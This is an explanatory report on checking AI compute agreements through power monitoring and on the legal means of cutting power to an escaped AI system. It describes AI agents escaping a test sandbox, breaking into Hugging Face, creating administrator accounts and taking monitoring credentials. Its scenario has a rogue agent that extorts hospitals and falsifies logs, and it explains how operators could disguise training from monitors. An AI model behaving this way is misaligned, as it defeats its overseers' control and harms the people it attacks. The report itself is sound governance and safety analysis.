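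Energy use gives only an imprecise estimate of computing capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has about 2.1 kW of IT load for each H100-equivalent, while New Carlisle has about 1.3 kW. An inspector who knew a site's power but not its type of chip could therefore overestimate its computing capacity by more than half. National totals, like those the economists used, are too coarse for finding individual sites, because a 10 MW data centre would account for less than one part in 100,000 of China's electricity use. Wasil and colleagues conclude that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

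Utility records also leave out any site that generates its own power, and a government hiding a data centre is unlikely to share them. Checking these records is more practical within one country, where a regulator can order a utility to cooperate, than between rival countries.

### When someone hides the site

The limits so far assume nobody is trying to hide a site. A determined government could disguise a data centre as another kind of industrial site, put it where people expect heavy electricity use, or conceal the building and its cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if sites were actively concealed, nobody could completely rule out hidden ones of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site of the larger size would be difficult to hide.

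Hiding a site may make its cooling less efficient, and secrecy makes it harder to hire builders and buy equipment. Workers can also reveal a site. The one in Abilene had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, any of whom could have talked to a journalist. Because of this possibility, several proposals for AI agreements include protection for whistleblowers. A small site needs far fewer people, so the risk of a leak is also lower.

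Scher and Thiergart think the best way to avoid detection may be to use many small sites. They agree that analysing the power grid could reveal large data centres, since 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. But a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little for power use to be a helpful clue. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips. If the sites could train one model together for 30% more than it would cost at a single location, a government that wanted to break an agreement could probably afford it. States can also produce substantial amounts of electricity discreetly. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that each can produce between tens and the low hundreds of megawatts.

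Scher and Thiergart's argument depends on how well training works across distant sites. Google had already trained a Gemini model across several data centres, but it connected them with its own very fast network. Twenty secret sites would need connections that were good enough for training and did not attract attention. Scher and Thiergart expect training across such sites to become feasible with acceptable losses, but they acknowledge that the field's progress is uncertain.

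Chips also become more efficient, by a factor of about 1.6 a year by one estimate. If that continued, a 10 MW site with chips two years newer could do about 2.5 times as much computing while looking the same from outside. If detection only works above a fixed number of megawatts, the amount of computing that can go undetected therefore grows every year.

Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments focus on tracking chips instead of searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips that matter, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the production line and check later that it is where its owner says it is. Most data centres are also irrelevant to an AI agreement, and some contain classified government systems that no country would want foreign inspectors to visit. Scher and Thiergart would still use satellites and power data to supplement chip tracking.

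Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when an agreement began. That search would have to find chips sold before tracking started, and electricity use and heat would mainly help find the ones in large clusters.

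## Can power readings show what a known site is computing?

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they could measure its electricity use to check whether the operator is keeping to an agreement. The total energy used sets an upper limit on how much computing the site has done. Changes in its power use over time also give clues about the kind of work, such as whether the chips are training a model or running one.

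### The most computing that the energy allows

A site with an IT load of 10 MW uses about 2.6 × 10¹³ joules in 30 days. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and its share of a server draws 1.275 kW, so at full speed it performs about 7.8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. Multiplying the two figures gives the ceiling:

*operations* ≤ *energy* × *operations per joule* ≈ 2 × 10²⁵

Training runs rarely keep chips at full speed. At 40% of the maximum, the site would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in the month. Proposed limits on a single training run range from about 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and the site would reach them at very different times:

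| Limit on a training run | Time to reach it at full speed | Time to reach it at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 1.5 days | 4 days |
| 10²⁵ | 15 days | 5 weeks |
| 10²⁶ | 5 months | 1 year |
| 10²⁷ | 4 years | 10 years |

An inspector with only a month's meter reading could rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations during that month, but not one of 10²⁴. The inspector could rule out the smaller run only if the site's average load stayed below about 0.5 MW, a twentieth of its capacity.

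The ceiling depends on the type of chip. If the site has chips that perform 2.5 times as many operations per joule as an H100, the ceiling rises to 5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who cannot count and identify the chips has to assume they are the most efficient ones the operator could have bought.

The energy used per operation also varies on a single chip. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an NVIDIA A100. Most of this 25-fold range came from the number format, because a chip uses less energy to multiply short, imprecise numbers than long ones. Even within one 16-bit format, energy use varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on which numbers the chip was multiplying.

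### How much work an operator could hide

Most monitored sites would be allowed to do some work, such as running a model for customers. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much extra computing an operator could hide behind this permitted work, even if the meter is perfectly accurate and the operator really did the work it declared.

The operator can do the declared work in the cheapest way, while the inspector has to allow for the most expensive way. The difference is spare energy that the operator can use secretly. An idle chip provides some more, because the A100 drew anything from 63 to 96 watts with no work running. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so the smaller of two quantities limits it:

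- *spare energy* / *energy per hidden operation*
- *spare time* × *speed of the hidden work*

In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity and the hidden work could equal 116% of it. The second figure exceeds 100% because the calculation measures capacity in 16-bit operations, and the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast. This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator at once, which may be impossible. But the researchers built a working example that hid 41% of a chip's capacity while using the same total energy as a run of only the declared work.

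The worst case falls to 34% if inspectors also rerun the declared work on their own hardware and measure its energy use. It falls further, to 7%, if they can assume that the hidden work resembles a real language model, which needs more energy than the least energy-intensive arithmetic, and to about 6% with a tighter estimate of idle power. However, rerunning the work helps only if inspectors know the clock speed of the operator's chips, and nobody has a deployable way to check that independently. Without such a check, the worst case stays at about 100%.

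The researchers did not extend these results from one chip to a whole site. If the percentages applied to the 10 MW example, the 41% the researchers actually hid would be about 8 × 10²⁴ operations a month. Even 6% would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴, slightly above the strictest of the proposed limits.

### Telling training from inference

In a large training run, the chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, typically about once a second. They draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they communicate. Power also dips briefly during the optimiser update, which changes the model's internal numbers. These swings are large enough that industry reports describe ways to damp them, according to *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), which presents a collection of power measurements.

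Inference also has phases. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements that distinguish the moment when a chip reads a user's prompt from the longer period when it generates the answer. But requests arrive and finish at different times, so a busy system's total power has no steady rhythm and follows user demand.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether these differences show up in a single chip's electricity supply. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200, a close relative of the H100, and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models in training and inference and of 25 kinds of non-AI activity. A program sorted recordings of models it had not seen into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.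 It did almost as well with one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second.

The researchers also tried four ways to make training look like inference. The program detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had not encountered that disguise before. The fourth mixes long stretches of inference with brief updates to a small set of added parameters. The program detected it only 48% to 88% of the time until the researchers added a rule that checks for the dip in power during an update, which raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

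A cheaper method uses measurements that the chips already make. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine counters built into NVIDIA chips, including power and temperature, once a second. Their average accuracy was about 98%, but it fell to 43% against the most effective disguise. More seriously, the operator's software reads these counters, so a dishonest operator could invent readings or replay old ones. An inspector's probe on the cable avoids this problem.

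Both methods depend on examples of training, and a disguise missing from those examples may defeat them. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that looked different. He hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among periods of inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It also detected training that ran alongside inference as a second process. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted operation, but the chip was active for only half an hour of that time. All the AI work used one small model on one chip, while a commercial operator might have to declare hundreds of different workloads.

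The operator could also sabotage the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one of the hidden training runs entirely and raised no extra alarms. It still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the fault. Inspectors would have to watch the operator make the recordings, preferably over several days, because a monitor set up with a short recording from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. Inspectors of nuclear warheads face a similar problem, since they have to establish that a reference copy is genuine before they compare a warhead with it.

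Reinforcement learning would be a harder test, and neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson included it. In this kind of training, a model produces many answers, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, so a power recording could show long stretches of inference with occasional updates, much like the disguised training that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. Every training recording in their main collection contained at least one complete update, but a five-second recording of reinforcement learning might contain none.

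A monitor like Kimpson's might flag those updates if the agreement banned them. If the agreement allowed some reinforcement learning, the updates would count as permitted work, and the monitor might stop flagging other training. When training made up 7% of the recordings that Kimpson's monitor learned from, the monitor no longer flagged ordinary training at all.

### One meter for the whole building

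A large site has tens of thousands of chips, so it would be much easier to put one meter on the main supply than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested the single-meter approach on simulated data, because they had no measurements from a large site. They look for the regular rise and fall in power during training, at around one cycle a second. This rhythm drifts when chips overheat or a network link slows down, so they follow it with a technique from sonar.

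In five-minute samples, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave false alarms in 1% of samples without a large run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A billing meter that records energy only every 15 minutes would not show the rhythm.

Varying the amount of work in each cycle by a very large factor was the only one of the eight disguises tested that worked well. Its best version hid training in 73% of the five-minute samples. But over a full day, the detection method caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The disguise also made learning less efficient. In a test, a very small model needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, though nobody knows whether the penalty would be as large for a frontier model.

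A large battery between the chips and the meter would be a simpler way to hide the computation. It could charge when the chips used less power and discharge when they used more, so that the meter recorded a steady load. Operators may install such batteries anyway, because swings in power use can cause problems for the grid. Inspectors could respond by metering the chips' side of the battery, or the battery itself, since its charging and discharging would track the chips' power use. If the batteries were inside the racks, inspectors would need meters there too.

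The method can also raise an alarm when nobody is training a large model, because any load that repeats about once a second can trigger it, including some large-batch inference. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the meter would detect their rhythm too, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that the rhythm does not show how large a run is. To judge a run's size, inspectors would have to rely on total energy, which is weak evidence against an operator who is trying to hide something.

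### Power sensors in proposed agreements

Most researchers who propose power sensors want to combine them with other checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification for sites that use thousands of chips over several months:

1. security features built into the chips
2. devices that intercept data travelling between chips
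3. sensors that measure physical quantities such as power
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. intelligence gathering by governments

The power sensors would help inspectors account for all of a site's computing. The operator would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun part of that work on secure computers to check the declaration. They would then compare the computing needed for the declared work with the total estimated from the sensors. A large gap would suggest undeclared work, but an estimate based only on energy has a wide margin of error, as the experiments on hidden work show.

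Inspectors could fit power sensors to existing data centres, while built-in checks might require replacing some chips. But engineers still have to develop suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and secure computers for the analysis. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

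Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring devices outside the chips. One of the four, a 2025 proposal by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also calls for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a violation.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest use of power monitoring. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. Operators would have to move their chips into monitored buildings and switch off any hardware whose activity inspectors could not verify. Inspectors would continuously check that this hardware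 stayed off. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Protecting the operator's secrets

Companies and governments may refuse these checks because they could reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights of AI models. An operator might worry that an inspector's probe would help a rival copy its model. Rerunning the declared work is even more intrusive, because the inspectors' computers would need the operator's code and data.

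Baker and colleagues suggest doing the analysis on small groups of computers that both sides can guard. The inspectors would learn whether the operator had complied without seeing the underlying data. Scher and Thiergart also discuss data centres that all parties trust, but call this "a tall order". Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with any of the equipment.

Measuring less would also protect secrets. A meter that takes a few readings a second at the building's supply presumably reveals far less than a probe that takes millions beside each chip, but it gives inspectors less information. In late 2024, before these experiments, Scher and Thiergart judged that identifying work from power use alone would probably be difficult if a government was trying to hide it. They thought temporary access to the operator's code would help, because inspectors could then record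 the power used by programs they had seen. But many operators would object to giving inspectors that access.

They consider limiting the network connections more promising. A group of 128 chips could have fast links within the group but only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

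### Proving that hardware is off

Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking that it is doing only permitted work. Permitted work can produce many different power readings, and a dishonest operator can try to imitate any of them. A disconnected chip should draw no power, so any reading above the meter's margin of error means something is wrong. Inspectors do not need to know the type of chip or record examples of permitted work, and a reading of zero reveals nothing confidential about a model.

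The chip has to be disconnected, because it still draws power when idle. The A100's idle power varied by 33 watts. That is enough to use about a fifth of the chip's capacity for the arithmetic that needs the least power, or about 4% for realistic language-model work, according to measurements by Kimpson and colleagues.

The checks also have to be continuous, since an operator could switch the chips back on after an inspector leaves. The meters must cover every source of power, including batteries and generators inside the site. Someone could remove the chips and run them elsewhere, so inspectors would need seals or cameras and periodic chip counts.

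Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even when every other check leaves doubt. They argue that once all the chips are in monitored buildings, the operator can cut the power to each building from a single point. This is optimistic for a large campus, where staff may need to disconnect the batteries in each hall separately, but they would have time to do that in a planned shutdown.

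The drawback is that the chips do no useful work while they are off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to accept an agreement more readily if reliable checks allow permitted work to continue. The rule that Scher and colleagues propose would also give operators a reason to help develop those checks, because they could not run their chips without them.

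## Could a government quickly and lawfully cut the power today?

Colgan and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough. They considered an emergency in which officials might have only hours to act and the operator might be unable or unwilling to help. A planned shutdown leaves time to disconnect all the halls of a data centre and check that they stay off.

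Loss of control is a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. When a criminal misuses a model or a system breaks down, officials can find an owner and order them to act. In a loss of control, the owner may be unable to comply. Officials may also have trouble finding the computers, since an escaped system could run at much smaller and less visible sites than the one where its developer trained it.

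### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

On the ladder of responses that Colgan and colleagues describe, disconnection from the grid comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor what the system is doing | The developer, or the company that deploys the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
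| 2. Disconnect it from the network voluntarily and revoke its credentials, such as passwords and access keys | The developer or a cloud provider | It has accounts or keys that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on computers that the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data-centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems; a court order could overcome a refusal, but takes time |
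| 5. Force others to disconnect the site from the internet | Network carriers, internet exchanges and the owner of the building | Officials must reach many private companies, and one missed route leaves the site connected; the legal powers are untested, a poor fit or both |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers outside the United States |

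The first two steps already look unreliable. Agents in tests have shown signs that they can evade monitoring, and some have obtained and used credentials their operators did not know about.

Officials would turn to the grid only after the other steps had failed, which could happen in four ways. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons. It might be willing but have no way to stop the system. The system might have taken over the developer's credentials and monitoring. Or the people responsible might not agree in time that they had lost control. These failures are very unlikely to all happen at once by chance, but Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause every one of them by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by feeding them false data so that nobody noticed a problem. Having several steps therefore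 gives much less protection than it would if they failed independently.

The developer's willingness to act is the most disputed of these points. *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI-risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off data centres that earn them money. As evidence, it cites companies that kept models online after tests in which the models planned to steal their own weights, finding reasons to dismiss each case. This is fairly weak evidence of how companies would act in an emergency, since they have much more reason to switch off a model that is attacking hospitals than one that misbehaved in a test.

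### A rogue agent on rented computers

In a disaster that threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues therefore consider a lesser emergency, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on computers that officials can identify.

In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model from its developer and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent in a colocation data centre, a building whose owner rents space and power to other companies. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the modified agent or its hardware, so step 3 is unavailable.

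Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's billing account. Nobody has a complete list of them, so step 2 also fails. The agent then extracts payments that it calls consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people trying to stop it. Throughout, it gives the firm falsified logs, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing unusual.

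A power cut looks more attractive here than in most scenarios because the agent is in a known building. But only the building's owner could switch off just the firm's racks, since the utility would have to disconnect every tenant. The scenario also assumes that the agent can't quickly start running again elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can move faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

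### Why a court order may work better

Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route to a shutdown if the companies involved do not act voluntarily. They call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop". An order to the utility would leave the agent running on any backup power, but a judge can order the data-centre operator to cut the power inside the site.

Backup power is one of the five reasons they think an order to cut the power could fail. Others include difficulty in locating the agent and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. The evidence on backup power has become stronger since the brief transfers in Virginia. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, citing the state's environmental regulator, reports that data centres ran on backup power for several days after a substation fire in Loudoun County in summer 2025.

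An American federal judge can act quickly by issuing a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. In 2011 the Justice Department obtained one against Coreflood, a network of computers that criminals had infected with malicious software. The court let officials take over the servers that controlled the network and send the infected machines a command to stop running the software.

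The Coreflood case is encouraging, but it involved human criminals. American computer-crime law mostly concerns people who knowingly or intentionally break into systems, and in the scenario above it may be that nobody intended the break-ins. The government could look for another legal claim, such as negligence by the firm, but its lawyers would have to work this out during the emergency. They would also need evidence, and the firm's logs would be false. If the operator then ignored the order, officials would have to go back to the judge or send someone to the building.

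### What existing laws allow

Several other laws and contracts allow someone to cut or redirect a data centre's power, and some work much faster than a lawsuit. Nearly all exist to protect the electricity supply or the people in a building. The last row of the table covers Britain, and the others cover the United States.

| Power | Who orders | Who acts | Speed | Grounds | Does an AI emergency qualify? |
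|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | A judge, at the government's request | Data-centre operator | Perhaps hours once the evidence is ready | A legal claim and imminent harm | Probably, if a suitable claim exists |
| Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | Energy secretary | Grid operators and utilities | Within a day | An electricity emergency | Doubtful |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | ERCOT | Utility or data centre | Within 30 minutes at some sites | A shortage of power on the grid | No, unless it causes a shortage |
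| Utility regulation | State commission | Utility | Usually weeks or months | Rates, reliability and safe service | Doubtful |
| Building and fire codes | Local official | Utility or firefighters | Minutes to hours | Immediate danger at the building | Only if the building itself is dangerous |
| Curtailment contract | Utility or grid operator | Data-centre operator | As agreed | Usually high demand on the grid | Only if the contract includes it |
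| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Ministers | Anyone the regulations name | Untested | A serious threat to welfare, the environment or security | Probably |

### Federal emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the US energy secretary the strongest emergency powers over electricity. The secretary can use them in wartime, or in an emergency arising from a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes". A government lawyer could argue that "other causes" include an AI system out of human control.

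It is less clear what the secretary could then order. The section covers temporary connections and the generation, delivery, interchange and transmission of electricity, which are all ways of getting power to where people need it. It does not expressly mention disconnecting a customer. The secretary might try to cut off a site by ordering a utility to deliver the site's power to someone else. A court would probably have to decide whether that was lawful, and it might not do so until after the emergency.

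Speed is less of a problem. When Winter Storm Fern threatened the Texas grid in January 2026, ERCOT applied for an emergency order and received it the same day, January 24, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The order took effect immediately and lasted through January 27. Both sides had some time to prepare, because Energy Secretary Chris Wright had already asked grid operators to be ready to use backup generators (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid*, 2026). An official facing a rogue agent might have no such warning.

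That order let ERCOT tell data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort, shortly before or during the most severe level of grid emergency. Two days later the department sent similar orders to PJM and the utility Duke Energy. Wittenberg (2026) calls this approach novel in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*. Data centres could have run their generators for as long as necessary without the usual limits on emissions and noise, but neither ERCOT nor PJM asked them to, according to Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power*.

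An order like these would help a rogue AI system by keeping the computers on and lifting the pollution limits that might discourage long use of diesel.

Section 215A, a newer part of the same act, might apply if the agent attacked the electricity system. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order measures to protect or restore the reliability of critical electrical equipment. The agent in the scenario above already has access to utilities, so the section might apply if it began to disrupt them. It would not apply while the agent was only extorting money from hospitals.

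### Texas can disconnect new sites to protect its grid

Texas's Senate Bill 6 (*S.B. No. 6*), which took effect in June 2025, goes further than federal law by making large new customers easier to disconnect. Its most important duty has no minimum size, although news reports often associate the law with data centres of 75 MW or more.

That duty concerns firm load shed, when a grid operator orders utilities to cut off customers because it has no other way to balance supply and demand. Any utility that serves a customer at transmission voltage must have a plan for cutting that customer's power use in such an event, and must install any equipment this requires before the customer connects. The duty covers customers that connected after December 31, 2025, except certain critical industrial sites and natural gas facilities. The utility should coordinate the cut with the customer where feasible,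 but does not need the customer's consent.

The 75 MW threshold, which the state's utility commission can lower, applies to a separate authority over sites with backup generators that can serve at least half of the site's demand and cannot export power to the grid. After ERCOT has used almost all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may direct a utility to make such a site either start its generators or reduce its load. In an AI emergency, this choice would defeat the purpose, because the operator could start the generators and keep every chip running. The commission's rules for connecting large loads, which would implement this authority, were still a proposal in April 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission Of Texas Issues Proposed Rules For Large Load Interconnections* (2026).

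The law also creates a voluntary scheme in which customers of at least 75 MW compete to sell reductions in their demand. ERCOT must give them at least 24 hours' notice, so the scheme suits a forecast winter storm much better than a fast-moving cyberattack.

The strictest rules apply to data centres that share a grid connection with an existing power plant. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes the first disputed case of this kind, which the commission decided in July 2026. The case concerned a planned 260 MW AI data centre, developed in partnership with Google, beside a 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County. In an emergency, the data centre must disconnect fully from the ERCOT system within 30 minutes of an instruction, without payment. ERCOT must give an hour's warning when practicable.

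The companies objected that stopping so quickly could damage servers and lose data. The commission replied that they had accepted this risk in exchange for a faster connection. The companies also claimed that ERCOT was counting the same wind farm twice, since a neighbouring data centre already had to cut 265.5 MW. The commission rejected this claim, reasoning that without both reductions, the second data centre could use the wind power that the first had given up. The conditions bind any future owner of the site.

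This decision shows that a regulator can require a frontier-scale AI site to disconnect quickly and without compensation, over its developer's objections. But the computers could keep running on other power, because the rule is meant to protect the grid and only requires the site to stop drawing from it. White & Case suggest that 30-minute shutdowns could encourage developers to install long-lasting storage or independent power plants. Crusoe, which first developed the project, is already building 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines on the wider site.

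Texas is therefore acquiring much of the equipment for a rapid cut, and operators who have practised using it. It has no legal ground to use that equipment when the grid is healthy. Legislators could add one fairly easily, but the order would also have to cover batteries and generators inside the site.

### State regulators, local officials and contracts

State utility commissions mostly regulate utilities' rates and terms of service. They usually act through hearings that take weeks or months, though some can issue interim orders in an emergency. Utilities' terms commonly allow them to disconnect a customer without notice if its wiring or equipment is dangerous. A harmful model running on safe equipment might not meet that test, and a utility that wrongly disconnected a customer could face a very large claim for damages.

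Governors may have more room to act than commissions. Many state disaster laws let a governor take control of private property during a declared disaster, which could include the breakers inside a data centre. Whether a governor could use these laws against a rogue agent would depend on how the state defines a disaster and whether a court accepted that the agent was one. Nobody has tested this use of the laws, but it seems a more promising basis for quick state action than anything in electricity regulation.

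Local officials can act within minutes. The International Building Code, a model code that most American states and cities have adopted in some form, lets a building official authorise disconnecting a building's utilities to remove an immediate hazard to life or property. Fire officials have similar powers. Firefighters routinely cut power inside buildings, so they might press a computer room's emergency power-off button.

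These powers depend on a danger at the building, such as a fire, exposed wiring or a leaking battery. An AI agent that attacks a hospital three states away is a danger to life, but the building that houses it may comply with every safety code. An official who ordered a disconnection on that basis would be using a building-safety law beyond its purpose. The data-centre operator might comply anyway, particularly if firefighters were at the door, but more because of persuasion than clear legal authority.

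A city could reserve broader authority when it approves a new data centre. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends a binding clause that lets the city reduce or temporarily shut off a site's electricity to protect residents' supply, for example in a heatwave. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warns that cities may need the cooperation of a utility or state commission to keep this right. The clause could also cover an AI emergency, but the city would need someone competent to decide when one had begun.

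Contracts are another way to agree on a shutdown in advance. In August 2025 Google announced agreements with two American utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its machine-learning work when demand on the grid is high. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Data Center Expert Warns Gigawatt-Scale AI Buildouts Could Trigger Rolling Blackouts* (2026) quotes an expert named Shah, who considers Google the leader in such arrangements. The same article reports that the power company NextEra is working with NVIDIA on ways to reduce or move data-centre work for a few hours in extreme heat or cold.

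An operator that has signed a contract to reduce its power use during peaks in demand has already consented to reductions and probably has software ready to carry them out, which would save time in an emergency. But the contract is meant for those peaks, and the operator normally chooses which jobs to slow, so a utility could not use it against a particular model. A new contract could name the model or the type of work and require a complete stop. It would still depend on the operator keeping its promise, because the usual penalty for breaking a commercial contract is financial.

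### Britain's broader emergency powers

British ministers have an emergency power that they can use even when the electricity supply is working normally. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Damage to welfare can include disruption to health services, communications or supplies of money, food, water or energy. An AI agent disabling hospitals and utilities could fit this definition, even though Parliament did not have AI in mind when it passed the act.

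The government can then make temporary regulations to prohibit specified activities and take over property. It could presumably use them to make a data-centre operator shut down a hall, a utility disconnect a building or a network company cut a connection. The monarch normally makes the regulations by order, on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if arranging such an order would cause serious delay. They lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones.

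The act has safeguards that could slow a decision. The need must be urgent, existing laws must be inadequate or too slow, and the measures must be proportionate. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it relied instead on public-health law and a new act of Parliament, so nobody knows how quickly officials could draft regulations for a rogue AI system. Like American officials, they would also have difficulty finding the agent and dealing with backup power. Still, Britain has a plausible legal basis for giving the order, which is a large part of what Colgan and colleagues find missing in the United States.

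### How OpenAI stopped its agents

The best-known attempt to stop AI agents that had escaped their limits took place in July 2026 and relied on software controls. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Some of the agents got out, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find material that would help them pass the test.

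OpenAI had seen warnings before then. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On July 5, after heavy agent activity had made an internal service unavailable, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

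The response that finally stopped them began almost a week after the break-in:

- **July 19:** An alert at 12:03 UTC drew attention to unusual activity, and at 17:37 UTC responders began to stop the active test runs.
- **July 20:** OpenAI blocked the test completely, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, disabled the agents' message boards and restricted outgoing network traffic. It also discovered that its agents were probably behind the break-in at Hugging Face.
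- **July 23:** Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of unreleased models and locked down the model weights.
- **July 25:** OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the main model involved and for models derived from it.
- **July 29:** Staff shut down one more version from the same family, which they had found after the earlier shutdown.

This response did not involve cutting the power. Doing so would probably have achieved little, because OpenAI could stop the work itself once it understood the problem. The research systems ran at least partly on a public cloud service, so cutting power to the building might also have stopped other companies' work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says "There's no single plug to pull", because advanced AI systems run across many computers.

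Detection took far longer than shutdown. Responders stopped the first runs about five and a half hours after the alert on July 19, but the agents had finished with Hugging Face six days earlier. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A government with complete authority over the power supply would have been no better off, because it would not have known there was anything to switch off.

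OpenAI also had advantages that nobody has in Colgan and colleagues' scenario. It owned the models, controlled the systems they ran on and wanted to stop them. The main model was a research prototype with no customers, so the shutdown is little evidence of how readily a company would turn off a product that millions of people pay for. Despite OpenAI's advantages, staff found another version to shut down six days after they thought they had finished. A developer would have much more trouble finding every copy on someone else's computers.

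According to Axios, OpenAI now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which could reduce a delay of hours to seconds. Such a system would have to be inaccessible to the agents. On July 19, while OpenAI was still investigating the alert, agents obtained credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool.

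## What would the proposed AI shutdown laws change?

Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed laws for AI emergencies that would let officials order a shutdown even while the grid is working normally. The proposals differ in who may give the order, what has to happen first, who must obey, whether the necessary equipment has to be in place beforehand, and who can review the decision.

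In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Companies could face fines of up to $2 million a day, and $20 million for defying an emergency order. House and Senate members have also introduced bills for an "AI Emergency Button". In California, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on September 18 to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Such an order mainly directs state agencies, so imposing a duty on private companies would probably require legislation.

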